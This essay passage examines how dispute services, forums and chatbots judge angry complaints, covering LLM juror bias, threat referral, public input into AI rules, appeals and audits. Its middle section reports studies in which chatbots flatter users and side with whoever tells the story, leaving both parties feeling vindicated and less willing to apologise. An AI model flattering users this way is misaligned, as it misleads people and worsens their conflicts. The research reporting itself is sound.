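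This experiment is encouraging for the tenant, but the evidence is indirect because it varied what the judges learned about a defendant, not how upset anyone sounded. GPT-4o is also now an old model. Strictness can be harmful too. If the tenant missed the service's deadline because she was in hospital, a sympathetic judge might find a lawful way to hear her claim, while a strict judge might not look for one. But sympathy could equally help a charming landlord who had no right to the money.

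Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, found that models can be consistent but still biased. The researchers gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a mock sexual assault trial in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers, and whether the complainant had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report. They collected 2,304 responses and compared them with the results of an earlier experiment on people.

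On average, the models estimated the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for people. Yet they returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people, so their threshold for convicting seems to have been higher. Their estimates also varied much less than people's. The models' odds of returning a guilty verdict were about 1.6 times as high for White defendants as for Black defendants, a bias in the same direction as people had shown. The odds were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one.

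The models also treated a longer delay as a reason for doubt, although delay had barely affected people's judgments. That bias could matter in ordinary complaints, because a tenant who is afraid of her landlord may wait until she has moved out to complain. Sun and colleagues did not vary how distressed the complainant seemed, so they did not test whether the emotional victim effect also occurs in models.

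### When ignoring emotion discards evidence

If a complainant's manner is weak evidence of her honesty, it is better to ignore it when deciding who is telling the truth. A service that ignores tone also treats articulate and inarticulate people more alike, and removes the incentive to fake tears.

But emotion can be evidence of something other than honesty. If the service can award compensation for distress, it has to find out how distressed the tenant was. Her anger may also be apt, in Srinivasan's sense, and then it is part of what she wants the service to recognise. A summary that includes only "deposit withheld, £900" leaves out that the landlord laughed at her.

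In these cases the service mostly needs information, which a complainant can give in any tone. A caseworker learns far more from "I haven't slept properly for three weeks and I had to borrow the deposit for my next flat" than from capitals. The service can ask every complainant how the dispute has affected them, so that reserved people have the same chance to answer as expressive ones. People can exaggerate in their answers, as they can in their tone, but a caseworker can at least check a claim about a loan.

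### When the chatbot has heard only one side

Before she files anything, the tenant may ask a chatbot whether she is in the right, and there is a good chance it will agree with her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster, but on average the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

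The forum's members had also read only the author's version, and they still blamed the author. So missing facts alone cannot explain the models' leniency. Researchers call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a test of this behaviour, reports that it is implicitly rewarded in the data developers use to teach models what people prefer.

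A sharper test is to let both parties tell their story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes "moral sycophancy" as taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng's group that models did this in nearly half of the forum's cases. The tenant and her landlord could therefore ask the same chatbot and both arrive at the dispute service feeling vindicated.

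Flattery from a chatbot makes disputes harder to settle. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair things in other ways. They also rated its answers as better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

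Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on 2,939 posts from the same forum to see how much the way a conflict is told affects the verdict. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same post again. Retelling the conflict from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%. These retellings tended to move the models from blaming one person to blaming both or neither, rather than simply favouring the other party.

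Asking for a verdict made an even larger difference. The models blamed the author alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they got just the story and could answer freely. Their free answers mostly offered support and practical advice. The 9.2% figure is rough, because a model sorted these answers into verdicts, and two people who did the same with a sample agreed only 66% of the time. Still, a service should not expect a chatbot's sympathetic advice to match the verdict it would give if asked for one.

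However, adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the author. Other cues can make them less likely to do so. *SyPS* (2026) points out that real users often express confidence, distress or a wish for validation, so a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate how readily a model agrees with them.

Cautious wording doesn't stop a model from favoring one interpretation either. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations. In 63 of 72 responses, they used words like "maybe" but built the whole answer around one interpretation. In the cases about a teacher and a student, they sided with the narrator in four of nine first-person versions and in none of nine third-person ones. These samples are very small, but the results are consistent with those of the larger studies.

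Even a model that doesn't flatter users could misjudge the tenant's anger, because whether it is justified depends on what the landlord did, and she is the only one describing it. She may leave out the hole in the wall because she has forgotten it or thinks it trivial. Even a convincing one-sided account may prove little. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the tenants who complain about a lost deposit were really cheated. If 90% of those tenants tell a convincing story, and so do 70% of the others (many of them sincerely), a convincing story raises the chance that the landlord cheated only from 50% to 56%.

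If the tenant also has an inspection report that shows an undamaged flat, the chance that they were cheated rises from about 56% to about 89%. This assumes that cheated tenants are six times as likely as others to have such a report, and that within each group, having one is unrelated to how well tenants tell their story. An impartial model with only the story should stay close to 56%, however moving the story is.

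A dispute service should also not use the same chatbot conversation to help the tenant write her claim and to assess it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that models told to answer as one party to a dilemma shifted blame onto the other party. An adviser may take sides, as a lawyer does, but a judge should start afresh with both parties' accounts.

### Japan's standard for angry customers

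Emotion also matters in a complaint because someone has to receive the complaint. Japan's parliament amended the country's main labour policy act in June 2025, and since 1 October 2026 the act has required employers to protect their staff from harassment by customers.

The act covers words or conduct by customers, clients and others connected with the business. The words or conduct must go beyond what is socially acceptable, given the nature of the work and other circumstances, and must harm the worker's working environment. The duties fall on employers, who must, for example, give staff somewhere to turn for advice. The act sets no penalty for the customer.

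"Socially acceptable" serves much the same purpose as "reasonable". A 2022 manual from Japan's labour ministry distinguishes whether a customer's demand is justified from whether the customer pursues it in an acceptable way. The ministry's older guidance on bullying by managers, under the same act, also specifies a reference person, the average worker, and judges the harm by how that person would feel.

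If the tenant were complaining to a Japanese letting agency, her demand for the deposit would be legitimate, and one message in capitals would probably be acceptable. Calling forty times in a night or threatening the clerk who answers would be unacceptable, even if the agency owed her the full deposit.

The act leaves the choice of methods largely to employers and does not require them to use AI. SoftBank's voice software, announced before the amendment passed, reduces the harm to staff without assessing whether a caller has gone too far. SoftBank said the software would leave a little anger audible so that staff could still tell what was happening. That is sensible, since a caller may be shouting because of a gas leak. Scoring callers against the legal standard would be harder, because the software would need information about what the company had done to them and what the worker's job normally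 involves.

### The tenant's complaint under two designs

Suppose the dispute service uses a language model to rewrite the tenant's message as a neutral statement before anyone decides the case. The landlord and the decision-maker see only this version: "The claimant says that the respondent kept her deposit without justification and mocked her when she objected. She asks for its return."

She can no longer lose the claim for writing in capitals, and the landlord doesn't have to read that she could kill him. Some evidence suggests that such rewording helps. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a model rephrased one person's messages in a heated political exchange. The other person had a better experience, and neither person changed their views.

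Rewriting can affect the verdict, though, because it turns a first-person story into a third-person one. That kind of change altered more than a quarter of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. Rewriting also hides a possible threat from the only people who might act on it. The worst mistake would be to rewrite the landlord's letter too. "Enjoy explaining to a judge why you can't afford a mop" would become "The respondent declines to return the deposit", and the file would no longer show the mockery she complained about.

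The other design treats tone as evidence. The model receives the message as she typed it and weighs her fury along with everything else. It may detect the threat and recognize how badly the landlord's letter hurt her, but it has no standard for deciding what the fury proves. One model might take it as a sign that she was cheated, another as a sign that she is unreliable, and either could reach a different conclusion if her name were Jason. The tone may also not be hers, since she could have asked a chatbot to make the complaint sound calm or devastated.

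| What the service has to decide | If it removes tone | If it treats tone as evidence | What would settle it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the landlord have a right to the money? | Her fury cannot sway the answer | Fury may pass for sincerity or for unreliability | The contract, photographs and repair bills |
| How badly did it affect her? | It may miss the harm | It favours people who show their feelings | Her answer to a direct question, with any proof of costs |
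| Can the landlord see her message? | He gets the neutral version | Someone has to edit it first | Reading each sentence as he would |
| Is anyone in danger? | It cannot tell | It may notice, or may overreact | A separate check of the original message |

Removing tone is the better design for the decision about the money, as long as it applies only to what the parties write to the service. The landlord's letter is part of the dispute and has to stay as he wrote it. The tenant should be able to correct the neutral statement before the landlord sees it, because she could lose the case if the model misses one "not". A separate reviewer with no say in the award can read her original message for signs of danger.

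The landlord needs the same chance to answer before the service decides. If he produces a bill for a new kitchen and a photograph of the old one, the tenant loses some or all of the deposit, although he was still wrong to laugh at her.

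## Deciding who sets the standard and how a user can contest it

If the forum hides the tenant's post or the dispute service suspends her claim, she may want to know who decided she had gone too far. Usually several people did, because the result depends on four decisions. Someone chose the reference person, for example an ordinary adult who has just lost a deposit. Someone judged how much worse it is to miss a threat than to act on a harmless outburst. Someone used that judgment to set the score above which the system acts. Finally, a reviewer or a model scored her message.

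These decisions call for different knowledge, so one body is unlikely to make them all well. Weighing a needless police visit against a missed threat is a question of values, and an engineer or a psychiatrist has no more authority on it than anyone else. Setting the threshold is mostly technical. Once people agree on how bad each kind of error is, simple arithmetic gives the threshold, and the hard part is finding which filter score corresponds to it. To judge a single message, someone has to read the whole thread.

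### Company staff, experts and lawmakers

At a chatbot company, the staff can make all four decisions on their own. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they disagreed. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) reports that several reviewers pushed OpenAI's leaders to alert local officials, and that the leaders closed the account instead. The best argument for leaving such decisions to staff is that they can act within hours and see the whole conversation, along with thousands of similar ones. The best argument against it is that the company has a stake in the result. It faces lawsuits and angry ministers if it fails to report a user who goes on to kill, but it rarely suffers when police visit a harmless user. After a disaster, a company therefore has a strong reason to report more people, whether or not the extra reports do any good.

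Clinicians know more about danger and have less to gain. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried giving them a limited role. About 600 members of the American public helped decide which outcomes a chatbot should aim for or avoid in mental-health conversations and which values it should respect. Seven mental-health experts refined the wording of these objectives before the public voted on them, and then wrote rules for achieving them.

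Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final sets of objectives. Support was at least 92% in every group the researchers compared, including those defined by age, religion and political party. In an earlier project, only 76% of the public approved a complete policy on mental health. Konya and colleagues suspect that people disagree less about what they want than about what will work.

The experts agreed less about the rules. For each rule, the researchers took the share of experts who thought it would help with an objective and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average score was 0.35. A rule would get that score if, for example, 45% of experts expected it to help, 10% expected it to hurt and the rest expected no difference.

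The objection to this arrangement is that people may agree on objectives because the objectives don't rank one another. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to keep people safe and to respect their privacy, but the tenant's case depends on which matters more when the two conflict. Voting for both doesn't settle that, so the experts have to settle it while writing the rules, and they end up deciding how bad each kind of error is after all.

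A legislature can settle such conflicts with more authority. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, on a Minnesota law journal's website, explains that American law currently lets a company give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it, but no federal law obliges it to do so. The EU's Digital Services Act does require platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

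Voters can remove legislators, and courts that apply a statute publish their reasons. But statutes are slow to change and govern only a small part of what platforms do. For nearly every angry post, the company sets the standard. Stieffatre reports in Agence Europe that the European Commission found platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

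### An outside body for hard referrals

Under Van Dort's proposal, companies would no longer decide whether to call the police. The proposal is modeled on the American law on child sexual exploitation. A company that knows of material showing such exploitation must report it to a national tipline, which passes it to the police, and the largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 if they fail to. The law does not require them to search for it. Van Dort would have companies send a similar tipline the content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. The tipline could then consult an independent body of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police.

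An independent body would have no product to protect. The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to alert officials could have taken their concerns to it, and it could judge threats against Anthropic's offices without being their target. It would also see cases from many companies, so it could learn which kinds of messages tend to precede violence, provided someone told it what happened afterwards.

The comparison with child exploitation is weaker than it looks, though, because a reviewer can usually recognise an illegal image from the image alone, while "I could kill him" may be a plan or a figure of speech. Reporting everything an algorithm flags would also be far too broad, since 11 of every 12 flags on the invented forum were false alarms. A company's own reviewers should read the flags first and send the expert body only the ones they are unsure about. Emergencies should still go straight to the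 police.

Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was not clearly imminent. Experts would face the same shortage of evidence as the company, but they would at least have to answer for their decision to someone other than shareholders.

### Communities, users and the public

Online communities already set many of their own limits. Reddit bans threats of violence across the whole site, and volunteer moderators add rules for each community, so one can forbid swearing that another allows. These moderators know how their members talk, which is the best reason to trust them with questions of tone. But a renters' forum has few landlords, and the landlord a tenant is angry with has no say in how much anger members may direct at him.

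Users can sometimes decide for themselves. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets users choose, while calm, who will hear about a serious suicide risk. This is easy to defend because the user bears most of the consequences. The same approach can't extend to threats against others, since a man who frightens his former wife should not get to choose how many messages it takes before anyone intervenes.

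A cross-section of the public seems a better choice than any of these for judging how serious each kind of error is, because anyone might one day send a misunderstood message or receive a real threat. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried something similar when they asked 1,002 American adults to draft principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought irrelevant, then trained a model on the most widely supported of the remaining 275 statements.

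Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote differently. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance of agreement in one group by the estimated chance in the other. Suppose 95% of one group agree with a statement, but only 40% of the other group, which is half the size, do. About 77% of all participants agree with the statement, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38, so it would miss the cut-off of about 0.72.

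*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group, but not a small one spread across both. If speakers of a dialect make up 5% of each group and all reject a principle that everyone else accepts, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes easily. The organisers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, though it can still remove those people's posts.

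About half of the ideas in the public's principles matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and the model trained on its principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Neither model sided with a user who complained about someone with too many items in the express checkout line. The public's model recommended giving people "the benefit of the doubt", and the other declined to judge the shopper.

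The public had no say on referral. The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything and new principles could not give it one. That was a fair technical reason, but a company can report users even if its model can't, and the question would have been worth a vote. The organisers also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues say that handling these conflicts will need much more human input.

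OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. They ranked four possible replies to each of several difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political, sexual or graphic content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

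OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it says that public input is less likely to change the rules highest in the document's hierarchy. The answers were therefore advice that OpenAI could ignore, but they were still useful. A researcher who read them realised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, something the automated analysis had missed.

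Neither project chose participants by lot or gave them time to argue with one another, as a jury does. A panel on how to weigh errors could do both. Its members might spend a weekend hearing from a woman whose threats nobody took seriously and a man whose joke brought armed police to his home, then say how many needless police visits they would accept to prevent one attack. An answer such as "about ten" would be far more useful to an engineer than a principle that the AI should be careful.

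| Decision | Who should make it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | A public panel for threats, and each community for manners | Members may not know how a minority talks |
| Cost of errors | A public panel, whose answer a legislature can overrule | A recent tragedy may dominate the discussion |
| Threshold | Technical staff, using the panel's costs | The company may quietly move it to save on reviewers |
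| Single case | A trained reviewer, with clinical advice if someone may be in danger, and the outside body for hard referrals | Managers may overrule the reviewer for reasons of their own |

### A floor for threats, with local rules above it

People who accept this division can still disagree about whether communities should have different standards. Suppose a man writes about his former partner on a forum where members regularly rage about theirs. If the forum decides how much anger is acceptable, her safety depends on the tolerance of strangers who have heard only his side. Those who want a common minimum standard think she is entitled to the same protection wherever he posts.

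Opponents of a common standard reply that whoever writes it will probably base it on their own manners. Raters did much the same when they marked African American English as offensive. A worldwide rule against "aggressive" language would barely affect people raised to complain quietly, but would require others to change how they talk to their friends.

Each side is right about something different, so an obvious compromise is to apply one rule on threats everywhere and let each community set its own rules on everything else, including capitals, swearing and insults. The shared rule could forbid any post that would make a reasonable person in the target's position, knowing what the target knows, fear violence. This works well for much of what the tenant might write. The renters' community can decide whether to allow her capitals, but no community should be able to let her add the landlord's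 address under "I could kill him".

The floor still depends on culture, however, because deciding whether words are a threat takes local knowledge, as Meta found with the Iranian slogan. A global company can set the same question for everyone, but it has to ask people who speak the language for the answer.

The compromise also doesn't deal with abuse that contains no threat. If 200 renters each call the landlord a parasite, every post may be within the forum's rules and above the floor, yet he may still be afraid to open his door. A rule about the total number of posts, such as a limit on how many people may post about one private person, would protect him, but it would also silence tenants he had cheated who tried to post after the limit was reached.

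A floor also limits only how lenient a community can be, not how strict. A forum run by letting agents could ban "hostile language about landlords" and remove every complaint that sounded hostile. The tenant can leave that forum for another, but she may have only one dispute service. A service that people can't avoid needs a limit on strictness as well, such as never refusing or suspending a claim for tone alone.

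A private chat has no community to set local rules, so the company's own manners apply by default to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several, each reflecting a different set of values. Having several would work well for deciding how bluntly a chatbot answers an angry user, but the likelihood of danger that justifies calling the police should not depend on which personality the user picked.

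### Keeping the argument public

Wherever a service draws the line, some people will disagree. *Speech Contestation by Design*, a 2023 law review article by Elkin-Koren and Perel, argues that AI filtering deprives the public of the chance to debate where the line should be. Its example is Manny Marotta, who retold the news of 1921 on social media as if it were happening live. In July 2021 he posted a report, with a photograph, that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party. Instagram removed it automatically and rejected his appeal.

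In court, lawyers would have weighed the post's value as history against the risk that it might mislead or incite people. Different judges might have reached different conclusions, and anyone could have read their reasons, criticised them or asked a representative to change the law. A filter settles the same conflict with one trade-off that its designers fixed beforehand and outsiders can't see.

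The history of provocation is good evidence for this argument. Gardner and Macklem could attack Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in Smith because he had published it, and the judges in Holley could reject it openly five years later. When an employee lowers a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, nobody outside the company can challenge the reasoning in this way.

Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that ordinary legal procedures could not handle the volume of posts. They propose instead to build two features of the legal system into the software, a separation of functions and "contesting algorithms" modelled on the two sides in a trial. For the tenant's post, the forum could train a second model to look for reasons to leave posts up, and call in a moderator whenever the two models disagreed. Appeals would go to a different team from the one that wrote the policy.

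Two models trained on labels from the same raters would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would need labels from other people, perhaps from renters and speakers of the dialects that the first misreads. An argument between two programs is also no more public than a single score, so the forum would have to publish a selection of the disputed posts, with names removed, and explain how it decided them. Private chats may reveal too much even without names, so a company might have to publish invented examples that resemble the real ones.

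### What a user needs to contest a decision

The tenant can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. If the forum hides her post without telling her, she will conclude that other renters don't care. She also needs reasons specific enough to answer. She can do little with "You broke our rules," but if the forum writes "We hid the sentence 'I could kill him' because your landlord could take it as a threat," she can delete the sentence or explain it. Someone then has to read her explanation along with the thread and the landlord's letter. That person should not have made the first decision and must have the power to reverse it.

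OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, promises less than this. OpenAI "may" tell a user about an enforcement action and the reasons for it, and "may reassess" the decision if the user appeals. If the appeal succeeds, the company will reverse the action. OpenAI may also act against users who misuse the complaints process, which could discourage an appeal from someone who has lost an account for being too angry.

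Some mistakes are much easier to contest than others. According to Constantin, adults whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. No document can prove that the tenant was only venting, so her appeal depends on a human who understands the context.

OpenAI describes appeals against enforcement decisions such as bans, but none against a referral to the police. It could hardly warn a dangerous user that officers were coming, but once the police have finished, it could usually tell the user what it reported and let them add an explanation to the record. Although an appeal at that stage can't undo the visit, it can remove a mistaken note from the account so that the next reviewer doesn't treat another angry message as a second warning sign.

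Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a post must tell the user how to challenge the decision. The user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to a certified independent body at little or no cost, or go to court. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same options.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People who think they have a good case are more likely to complain, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

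Far fewer disputes reach an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the 2,907 decisions where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In another 7,378 cases, the Centre found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. Including these defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but they show only that the platforms failed to cooperate.

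The Centre found that platforms had wrongly removed some content and wrongly left other content up. It disagreed with 12 of 20 removals under rules on violence and crime, and with 17 of 40 under rules on harassment and bullying. It also disagreed with the platform in 138 of the 183 cases where someone had complained that content about violence or crime was left up. Its decision about a Dutch TikTok user is a useful comparison for the tenant. TikTok had suspended the user over content that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre agreed that this promoted or incited violence.

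Winning may not help the user much. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms must engage with its decisions in good faith but don't have to follow them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. People who complained to User Rights got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. Everyone who wrote the article works for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success, but these figures do little to promote it.

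The larger limitation is that Appeals Centre Europe asks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions for human rights. The tenant could argue there that her post was not a threat under Facebook's rules, but she could not easily argue that the rules compare her with the wrong person. The Centre also covers only six social media platforms and no chatbots.

### Records that an outsider can check

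Individual appeals will not reveal a standard that is slightly unfair to many people, because each appeal concerns only one decision. Outsiders need figures to detect that kind of unfairness. In October 2026 OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, on the months from July to December 2026, should appear early in 2027. Rijo writes that it will explain how the company detects and responds to violence and similar dangers, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

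OpenAI promises "meaningful findings" but has not said which data it will publish, and it will decide for itself what is meaningful. As Rijo points out, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or how often its age checks are wrong.

Even a complete count of referrals would not show whether OpenAI treats an expressive user as fairly as a reserved one. An independent auditor would need at least four kinds of evidence from any service that judges how upset people are:

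- **Paired messages.** The auditor submits pairs that differ only in dialect, or only in a clue to who the writer is, such as a name. People who speak the dialect should write that version, because a model's imitation may be a caricature. The auditor records what the service did as well as the score.
- **Error rates by group.** The service reports false alarms and misses separately for each group that it can identify lawfully. The misses come from a random sample of unflagged messages.
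- **Appeal outcomes.** The service publishes how many people it penalised, how many it told, how many appealed and how many won, and how long they waited.
- **A dated record of threshold changes.** Each entry gives the old and new values, the reason, the person who approved the change and its effect on the number of flags. Changes to written criteria belong in it too.

The pairs are useful because most harmless messages will pass in both versions, so the auditor can concentrate on the rest. Suppose the auditor tests 2,000 harmless pairs, and the service flags both versions in 8 pairs, only the dialect version in 60, and only the standard English version in 12. If dialect made no difference, the 72 pairs with different results should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 60 to 12 would almost never happen by chance.

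Appeal figures can hide mistakes against groups that rarely appeal. Suppose a service wrongly suspends 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 400 people appeal in the first group but only 100 in the second, where people expect nobody to listen. If every appeal succeeds, the service will seem to have made four times as many mistakes with the first group. An auditor should therefore also review some suspensions that nobody contested.

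The dated record would take the least effort of any item on the list, and companies will perhaps like it least. If OpenAI had kept a public one, anyone could check whether it began loosening its referral criteria before or after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.
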